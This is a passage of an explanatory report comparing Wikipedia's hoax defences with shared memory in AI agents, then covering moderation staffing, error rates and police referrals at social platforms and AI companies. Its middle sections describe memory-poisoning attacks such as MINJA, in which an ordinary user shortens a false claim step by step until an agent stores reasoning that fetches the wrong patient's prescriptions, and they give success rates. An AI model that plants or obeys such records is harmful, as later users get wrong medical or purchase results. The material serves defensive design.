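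Well-written hoaxes are harder to spot. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles that Wikipedia's editors had eventually found and deleted. Patrollers check most new articles within an hour of creation. The table shows how long after this check an editor flagged each article as a hoax.

| Time since the patrol check | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
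| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

A Wikipedia hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. An article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", had "good article" status for about five years. Most long-lived hoaxes had only a few readers a day, but 24 got more than 10,000 views.

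These figures probably make Wikipedia look better than it is, because they leave out hoaxes nobody has found. They also leave out false facts in otherwise accurate articles, which are closer to a single bad entry in an agent's memory.

Kumar and colleagues also asked people to pick out the hoax from a pair of articles without looking anything up. The participants were right 66% of the time, while a classifier was right 86% of the time. People tended to trust well-formatted articles. The classifier also used data on how often other articles had mentioned the subject beforehand and what else the author had edited. Real subjects usually come up elsewhere before they get their own article, and people who write hoaxes often open an account just to do so. Software that checks a shared memory could use similar evidence.

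Even Wikipedia doesn't have enough patrollers to review everything. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* found that 68% of edits to Swedish Wikipedia in October 2024 were still unreviewed, although a model rated most of them low risk. German and Polish Wikipedia had a noticeable share of unreviewed edits with higher risk scores.

### Page protection and history

Administrators can protect a page that vandals keep attacking. Semi-protection blocks edits from anonymous users and very new accounts, while full protection lets only administrators edit. Protection works against vandalism that no filter recognises, but it also excludes honest newcomers. When other wikis began to require accounts, the main loss was good edits from such newcomers.

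Wikipedia can leave most pages open to editing because it keeps every earlier version, along with its date and author. Any editor can compare two versions and restore the older one, so repairing a page usually takes less effort than vandalising it skilfully.

Restoring a page doesn't correct copies of it. In 2005 someone edited the Wikipedia article on the journalist John Seigenthaler to link him to the Kennedy assassinations. The claim stayed on Wikipedia for about four months, and on sites that copied its articles for another three weeks.

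### Agents with one memory for many users

Some AI agents also keep a single store for many users. A team's assistant might save what each chat channel is for, and a service might save its solutions to past tasks and reuse them for other customers. EHRAgent, a research system that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, saves each question with its reasoning and code. When a new question arrives, it retrieves the four most similar saved questions, with their reasoning and code, and gives them to the model as examples.

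A well-designed store would share only what is useful to others. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes keeping reusable experience separate from each user's preferences and notes that a real service would also need consent and safeguards against unintended sharing.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which a search of a pooled memory returned one user's private entries to another. Dividing the store by user or checking who owned each entry could prevent this, but these measures don't help with a false lesson in the part of the store meant for everyone to read.

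### How an ordinary user can plant a record

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack against agents with shared memory. The attacker can ask questions and see the answers, like any other user, but can't edit the memory directly or change what other people ask.

Suppose an attacker wants the agent to fetch patient B's prescriptions whenever someone asks about patient A. He asks about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now saved under B, because without it the agent would save a correct record. The agent accepts the claim, looks up patient B, and saves the exchange, including reasoning that begins with a step such as "Data of A saved under B".

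This record isn't ideal for the attacker, because his question contains an odd claim that other people's questions won't. He asks again with a slightly shorter version of the claim, and the agent retrieves its earlier record as an example and repeats the same reasoning. After four or five rounds of shortening, he can ask about patient A without any false claim and still get patient B's data. The memory now contains an ordinary question paired with false reasoning that the agent wrote itself.

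The table shows how often the agent produced the false reasoning when answering the attacker's questions, and how often it later did so when answering a victim's.

| Agent and aim of the attack | Attacker's questions | Victim's questions |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, wrong patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, wrong medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping agent with GPT-4, wrong product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
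| Shopping agent with GPT-4o, wrong product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Agent answering exam questions, wrong answer | 100% | 68.9% |

The rates averaged 98.2% and 76.8% over all the tests. Performance on unrelated questions hardly changed for the medical and shopping agents, so most users would have had no reason to suspect anything. Performance fell by 10 percentage points for the agent answering exam questions.

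The shopping agent saved a record only if the user was satisfied with the result. This didn't stop the attack, because the attacker was the user judging the result.

The 76.8% figure is probably too high for a large, established service. In the medical and shopping tests, the researchers mixed 15 attack questions with only 50 ordinary ones, none of which mentioned the patient, drug or product under attack. A real memory might hold thousands of records, including correct ones on the same subject. Raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 cut the wrong-patient attack's success rate from 69% to 31%. But the wrong-medication attack still succeeded 89% of the time and the shopping attack 98%, so a larger memory doesn't always help much.

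Screening the questions caught most attacks in the medical tests but missed most of those in the shopping and exam tests. A detection prompt that described the false claim about patient data caught 261 of 270 medical attacks, but none of the others. A general prompt asking about any potential risk caught 244 of the 270 medical attacks, 39% of the shopping attacks and 32% of the exam attacks. It also wrongly flagged 3 of 50 harmless questions in one medical test and 34 of 50 in the other.

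A separate memory for each user would prevent the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account, which is much harder than asking questions. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which Dong and colleagues mention as an example of shared memory, lets OpenAI use people's data for training but doesn't put one user's saved notes into another's conversation. MINJA is more relevant to team assistants and services that reuse past solutions.

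Saved procedures, or skills, may be especially risky. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks that hid harmful text in an ongoing session, in memory and in reusable skills, and found skills the most vulnerable overall. Agents that resisted an attack within a single request could still be compromised when the harmful text stayed inactive until a later request.

### Contamination without an attacker

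Honest users can cause similar errors. Suppose one person asks a hospital agent how many patients there were last year and explains that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and saves the exchange. A colleague who means the previous calendar year then asks the same question and gets the wrong number.

Yang and colleagues studied such cases in *No Attacker Needed*. They tested EHRAgent on two hospital databases, and another agent in a simulated Slack workspace where everyone shared one conversation history. They wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user but wrong for others, then compared the agents' answers to later users with and without the earlier user's exchange in the store.

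They also tried having a language model clean each exchange before the agent saved it. The model was supposed to keep facts and useful steps but remove personal preferences and local definitions. If it couldn't separate them, it saved nothing.

| Shared store | Later answers that changed | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital database eICU | 71% | 33% |
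| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

These rates show that an agent can easily mistake one person's preference for a general rule. They don't measure how often contamination happens in a normal workplace, because the researchers chose conventions and later questions that were likely to clash. All the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Cleaning worked much better on Slack because the conventions there existed only as text. In the hospital tests, cleaning could remove the sentence defining "last year" but leave the code that calculated the past 12 months. The agent then copied the code for the next user.

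Better software could find and remove a rounding rule, which might occupy a single line, but a whole way of working is harder to remove because it affects the program's order and structure. Cleaning reduced this kind of contamination only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU. Yang and colleagues suggest writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code.

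Users would have struggled to notice many of these errors. On eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. Someone who asks how many patients there are and gets a plausible number has little reason to check it.

### Which of Wikipedia's defences are missing

Some of Wikipedia's defences have fairly close equivalents for shared memory, but the ones that rely on people seeing the content mostly don't.

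| Wikipedia's defence | Equivalent for shared memory | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edit filters | Checking or cleaning an entry before saving it | Misses some attacks, and conventions hidden in code |
| ClueBot NG | Software that scans saved entries and removes bad ones | False records can look like ordinary ones |
| Human patrol | Someone who reviews new entries | Absent from the agents in these experiments |
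| Discovery by readers | Showing users which entries an answer relied on | Absent from the agents in these experiments |
| Page protection | Restricting who can write about sensitive subjects | One subject may be spread over many entries |
| Page history | Dated versions with authors and sources | Removing an entry leaves later records based on it |

An equivalent of ClueBot NG would be valuable, since an agent may act on a false entry within minutes. But it would be difficult to build one by comparing entries' embeddings. Dong and colleagues found that the embeddings of malicious and ordinary records were too mixed together to separate. Evidence about who wrote the entries might work better, as it did with Wikipedia hoaxes. For example, a new account that saves 15 records about the same patient is suspicious even if each record looks normal.

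Human patrol is more practical for a small team than for a public service. If a team's assistant saves 20 shared entries a day, one person could read them in a few minutes. The reviewer would also know most of the authors and could ask what "last year" meant. A service that saves a million solutions a day could review only a sample, or the entries it reuses most. It could also accept changes to the most sensitive entries only from people with a good record.

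A bigger problem is that users don't read the entries themselves. A Wikipedia reader who sees a false sentence can correct it on the spot, but someone who asks an agent a question sees only the answer. Listing the entries behind each answer would help here too, as it would with an assistant's personal notes. Few people would read the list every time, but few Wikipedia readers check an article's history either, and one person who spots a mistake can fix it for everyone.

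Deleting a false entry takes more work than on a wiki, because records that came from the entry can remain. This also happens in a personal memory, but in a shared store those records can mislead other people too. A log of which entries the agent retrieved for each answer would show which records may have come from the false one. Some of these records will be sound, because the agent can retrieve an entry without it influencing the answer. The service could set them all aside, redo the answers without the false entry, and tell the people who had received wrong ones.

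## Staffing the response to abuse

A company that runs a chatbot has to pay people to check its alerts, investigate attacks and repair the damage, whereas Wikipedia's patrollers are volunteers. Social networks have employed such people in large numbers since about 2017. Much of what outsiders know about their work comes from lawsuits and the transparency reports that large platforms publish under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

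### From the filter to the lawyers

Automated filters process the most material. Some compare uploaded images with a database of known illegal ones, and others use classifiers to look for new violations. The filters remove some items and send others to front-line reviewers, who apply the written rules item by item. Platforms outsource large parts of this work, according to *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, 2025).

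According to X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024, a front-line reviewer who can't decide whether a reported post is illegal can ask for a second or third opinion. The reviewer can then pass the case to a specialist in policy or legal requests, who may also know the post's language. The hardest cases go to the company's own lawyers, and X tells the other reviewers what the lawyers decided. Separate investigators look for groups of accounts trying to evade the rules.

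Reviewers also test the filters. Before X launches an automated rule, they check a random sample of the items it flags. Afterward, staff watch for sudden changes in the number of flagged items or successful appeals, and engineers adjust the rule if something looks wrong. A company that dismissed all its reviewers would also lose its best way of measuring its filters' mistakes.

Two smaller groups deal with emergencies. Engineers on call can switch off a feature or restore an earlier version at any hour, and a few senior staff decide whether to tell the police about a user.

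### Headcounts since 2017

In May 2017, after people had broadcast killings and suicides on Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would add 3,000 reviewers to its existing 4,500. By the end of 2018, Facebook had about 30,000 people working on safety and security, about 15,000 of them reviewers. Google promised in December 2017 to have more than 10,000 people dealing with content that broke its rules.

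Some companies have since made large cuts. X listed 2,294 moderators in its first EU report, according to the Daily Dot, and 1,275 a year later. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2024. Social Media Today puts the figure for the first half of 2026 at 3,738, slightly more than in the previous six months.

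| Company | Period | Moderators |
|---|---|---|
| X (worldwide) | Autumn 2023 | 2,294 |
| X (worldwide) | Early 2024 | 1,849 |
| X (worldwide) | April–September 2024 | 1,275 |
| TikTok (EU) | October–December 2023 | 6,287 |
| TikTok (EU) | January–June 2024 | 6,354 |
| TikTok (EU) | July–December 2025 | 3,674 |
| TikTok (EU) | January–June 2026 | 3,738 |

X lost 44% of its moderators in about a year, and TikTok lost 41% in two. Their totals aren't directly comparable, because X's moderators also work on matters outside the EU. According to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*, X had one moderator for every 297,458 users worldwide in early 2024. TikTok now has one for about every 50,000 users in the EU.

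### What the cuts did

The best evidence on the effect of cuts comes from X after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required the company to answer questions about its staffing. By the end of May 2023, X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849, and its trust and safety engineers by 80%, from 279 to 55. Its median response to reports of hateful conduct had become 20% slower for public posts and 75% slower for direct messages.

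Hickey and colleagues (2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech on X was about 50% higher in the months after the purchase than before it. But X had also restored thousands of banned accounts and changed its rules, so the staff cuts can't explain the whole rise. The slower responses are easier to connect to the cuts.

The European Commission asked X for internal documents after the company reported almost 20% fewer moderators and less coverage of European languages, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*.

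### One moderator for Polish

A platform can have many moderators but few or none who know a particular language. Of X's 1,275 moderators in 2024, 1,117 worked mainly in English. X had about 9.1 million monthly users in Poland and listed one moderator who knew Polish, as a secondary language. It had 8.4 million users in the Netherlands and listed nobody who knew Dutch.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators for each language with the amount of content in it. On X, Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian despite having 78 times as many posts. For the same amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 7.5% as many moderators as English on X and 55% as many on YouTube. About 16 million people in the EU used X in countries where it had no moderator for the national language.

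A chatbot company could have the same problem with ratings. If nobody on the staff reads Polish, human reviewers are less likely to catch a group that submits false ratings of Polish answers. Machine translation helps, but a reviewer who relies on it can miss slang, irony and local politics.

### Harm to reviewers

Front-line reviewers may spend whole shifts looking at violence and child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators and guaranteed each at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis. Facebook didn't admit wrongdoing but agreed to offer more counselling and change its review tools, for example by muting videos by default.

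Building an automated filter can expose people to the same material. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm to help OpenAI train a classifier. They worked for a contractor called Sama and took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Workers told *Time* they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the number at 70. One man described recurring visions after reading a passage about the abuse of a child. Sama ended the contract eight months early.

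A lawsuit and a few interviews show that reviewing can injure the people who do it, but not how common such injuries are. A company can reduce the harm by blurring images, rotating staff between subjects and limiting their hours on the worst material, but then it needs more people.

### How many alerts, and how many people

Most alerts about rare abuse are false, as with hidden networks of accounts, and someone has to read them all. Suppose people have ten million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 1,000 of them (1 in 10,000) are abusive. A detector that catches 90% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 900 true alerts and 99,990 false ones. Reviewers then have about 100,900 alerts to read each day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

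To turn alerts into jobs, suppose there are 20,000 a day and each takes three minutes:

20,000 × 3 minutes = 1,000 hours of work a day

1,000 hours ÷ 6 productive hours per shift ≈ 167 reviewers on duty

167 × 7 ÷ 5 ≈ 233 reviewers on the payroll

The last step accounts for each person working five days a week while the service runs for seven. It leaves out holidays, illness, training and second opinions. If the company limited reviewers to four hours of difficult material per shift, it would need to employ 350 people.

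The table applies the same method to the ten million conversations, with a detector that always catches 90% of the abuse.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers on duty | Reviewers on the payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,890 | 0.9% | 841 | 1,177 |
| 0.1% | 10,899 | 8% | 91 | 127 |
| 0.01% | 1,900 | 47% | 16 | 22 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate saves far more work than speeding up reviews. One way to lower it is to have a slower, more capable model check each alert before a person does. If that model dismissed 95% of the false alerts produced at the 1% false-alarm rate and kept 90% of the true ones, about 5,800 alerts a day would remain, enough work for 48 reviewers on duty. But the two models together would miss 190 abusive conversations a day instead of 100.

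These are averages, and raids can peak within hours. The 167 reviewers, spread over three shifts, can clear about 830 alerts an hour. If a crowd caused 10,000 extra alerts, the reviewers would need 12 hours to clear them even if they did nothing else. At that point, an engineer who can find what the alerts have in common, write a temporary rule and pause training is more useful than another dozen reviewers.

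### Measured errors of automated reviewers

Automated systems already make most removal decisions on some platforms. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. A person was involved in the other 6 million or so.

The DSA requires platforms to report how accurate their systems are. Two of the measures are precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

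| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a moderation filter, as Facebook's figures show. When only 1 item in 10,000 breaks the rules, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. Facebook's system is usually right when it flags something but misses almost half of the violations.

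YouTube's recall would mean that its system misses 998 of every 1,000 violations. It reported 99.96% recall for adverts, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures measure the same thing. They found inconsistencies in every platform's reporting, so this table is not a reliable basis for ranking the companies.

Appeals also reveal moderation errors. When X removed English posts for violent speech in 2024, users appealed just under 5% of both the automated and the human decisions. X reversed 22.6% of the appealed automated decisions and 10.0% of the appealed human ones. Software may have handled different kinds of posts, so it wasn't necessarily twice as error-prone. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, platforms lost 52% of the resolved disputes that users took to independent bodies set up under the DSA, though users who go that far probably have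 stronger cases than most.

In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If the total was 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million mistakes. One tired reviewer can get only a few hundred decisions wrong a day, but a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

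Meta is introducing more advanced AI for enforcement and also using AI to estimate how much harmful content remains. If similar models do both jobs, they may miss the same content, and the estimate would then be too low. The estimates already depend heavily on who does the labelling. When Meta improved its reviewers' training and procedures, the measured share of Instagram views that involved adult nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an apparent rise that Meta attributes to those changes.

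### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers to check ongoing conversations for violations, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI uses classifiers and reasoning models, and its staff may review what they flag, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Neither account gives an error rate.

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans. The table uses its half-yearly totals, from *Platform Security* (2025) to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

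| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. The 42,000 reversals are a minimum count of wrongful bans, because most banned users never appeal. Some banned users had broken no rule about content, since Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts in countries it doesn't serve.

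Appeals alone can occupy a sizeable team. Anthropic received about 2,200 a day in that half-year. If each took ten minutes, the company would need 61 reviewers on duty and 86 on the payroll. Anthropic doesn't publish how many reviewers it has, and its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* promises a reply "as soon as we can". By comparison, TikTok has reported that it reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today.

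OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period. The difference could come from numbers of users, kinds of product or methods of detection, so it doesn't show which company is more vigilant. OpenAI's page gives no totals for bans, appeals or referrals to the police.

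OpenAI reports response times for the EU, but its method can hide delays. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the median for a category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory receives. If two subcategories each got five reports and had a median response time of one hour, and a third got 1,000 reports and had a median of 48 hours, the category's reported median would be one hour.

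More information about ChatGPT's moderation staff may become public. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT's search service, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that services of that size have to report how many people moderate content in each EU language. Those reports would cover the people who review content, but not the people who check ratings before training.

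### When to call the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a school, DW reported. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had discussed whether to alert the police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026).

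In this case the detector worked and people read the alert, so more front-line reviewers would probably have made no difference. The outcome depended on the threshold for referring an account to the police. OpenAI had loosened that threshold before the letter, to allow for users who plan violence without discussing the target, means and timing with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police.

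A lower threshold also means the police investigate more harmless people. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 accounts with violent conversations in a month and one of the owners is planning an attack. If the company refers all 1,000, the police have to look into 999 people who were writing fiction, venting or asking odd questions. If it refers only the 50 that worry its experts most, the police can take each one more seriously, but the attacker may not be among them. OpenAI's public figures don't show how many people it refers or how often the police find a real threat, so outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is a good one.

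The original decision is also hard to judge without the conversations. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The next month, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (paNOW, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

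The ban achieved little because the attacker had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed it, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public. Staff who ban someone for a serious threat should therefore also decide who will look for a new account, and for how long.

### Can models replace most reviewers?

There is a good case for handing most front-line decisions to models. Models don't get PTSD, can review posts in many languages at any hour, and can apply a new rule everywhere as soon as the company adopts it. At ten million conversations a day, people could read only a tiny sample. TikTok's figures suggest that a large platform can already make most of its removals without human review.

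But those figures include only the violations the software found. A new attack is likely to be among those it missed, because nobody has labelled examples of it yet. The filters that missed plain false statements in assistants' memories had a similar weakness. And once attackers find a gap in a model, every conversation with that model is exposed.

Languages with little training data are another problem. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more text won't be enough, because developers designed both the models and their text preprocessing mainly for English. Models have improved a lot since then, but a company should measure their errors in each language before it lays off the staff who speak it.

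The two views conflict less if we separate the kinds of work. Models can probably take over most decisions about familiar abuse, the work that occupies most front-line reviewers. Companies will still need people to label random samples, hear difficult appeals, investigate new attacks and decide when to involve the police. They would need fewer people than in 2018, but those people would need more experience and authority. At X in 2024, about a third of moderators had been in their role for less than a year.

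### Posts for feedback and memory

False ratings and false memories need a different kind of review. A single thumbs-up provides too little information to review, so the team should examine groups of suspicious ratings. If software flags 20 groups a day and each takes an hour to investigate, the company needs three or four analysts on duty and about five on the payroll, which even a fairly small company could afford.

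| Post | Regular work | What the person can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback analyst | Checks unusual groups of ratings before each training run | Keep them out of the run |
| Release engineer on call | Watches tests and complaints after each update | Pause training or restore the previous checkpoint |
| Memory analyst | Checks new shared entries and reports of false ones | Hide an entry and the records based on it |
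| Account investigator | Looks for the people behind an attack | Suspend accounts and have their ratings set aside |

The last column matters as much as the others. A feedback analyst who can only write a memo may have no more effect than the testers who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT‑4o. A company that updates its model every five hours can't wait for a weekly meeting.

Covering the on-call post around the clock takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks. The 168 hours in a week require 4.2 people, and holidays raise that to five or more. A small company could let engineers sleep while on call, as long as an alarm wakes them, or it could stop releasing updates at night.

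The memory analyst needs stricter limits than the others. A team's shared entries are meant for colleagues to read, but a personal memory may record someone's illness, debts or divorce. To check whether the same sentence has been planted in many accounts, the analyst could have software search for it and report only a count. The analyst would open a person's notes only if that person had asked for help or agreed to let the analyst read them.
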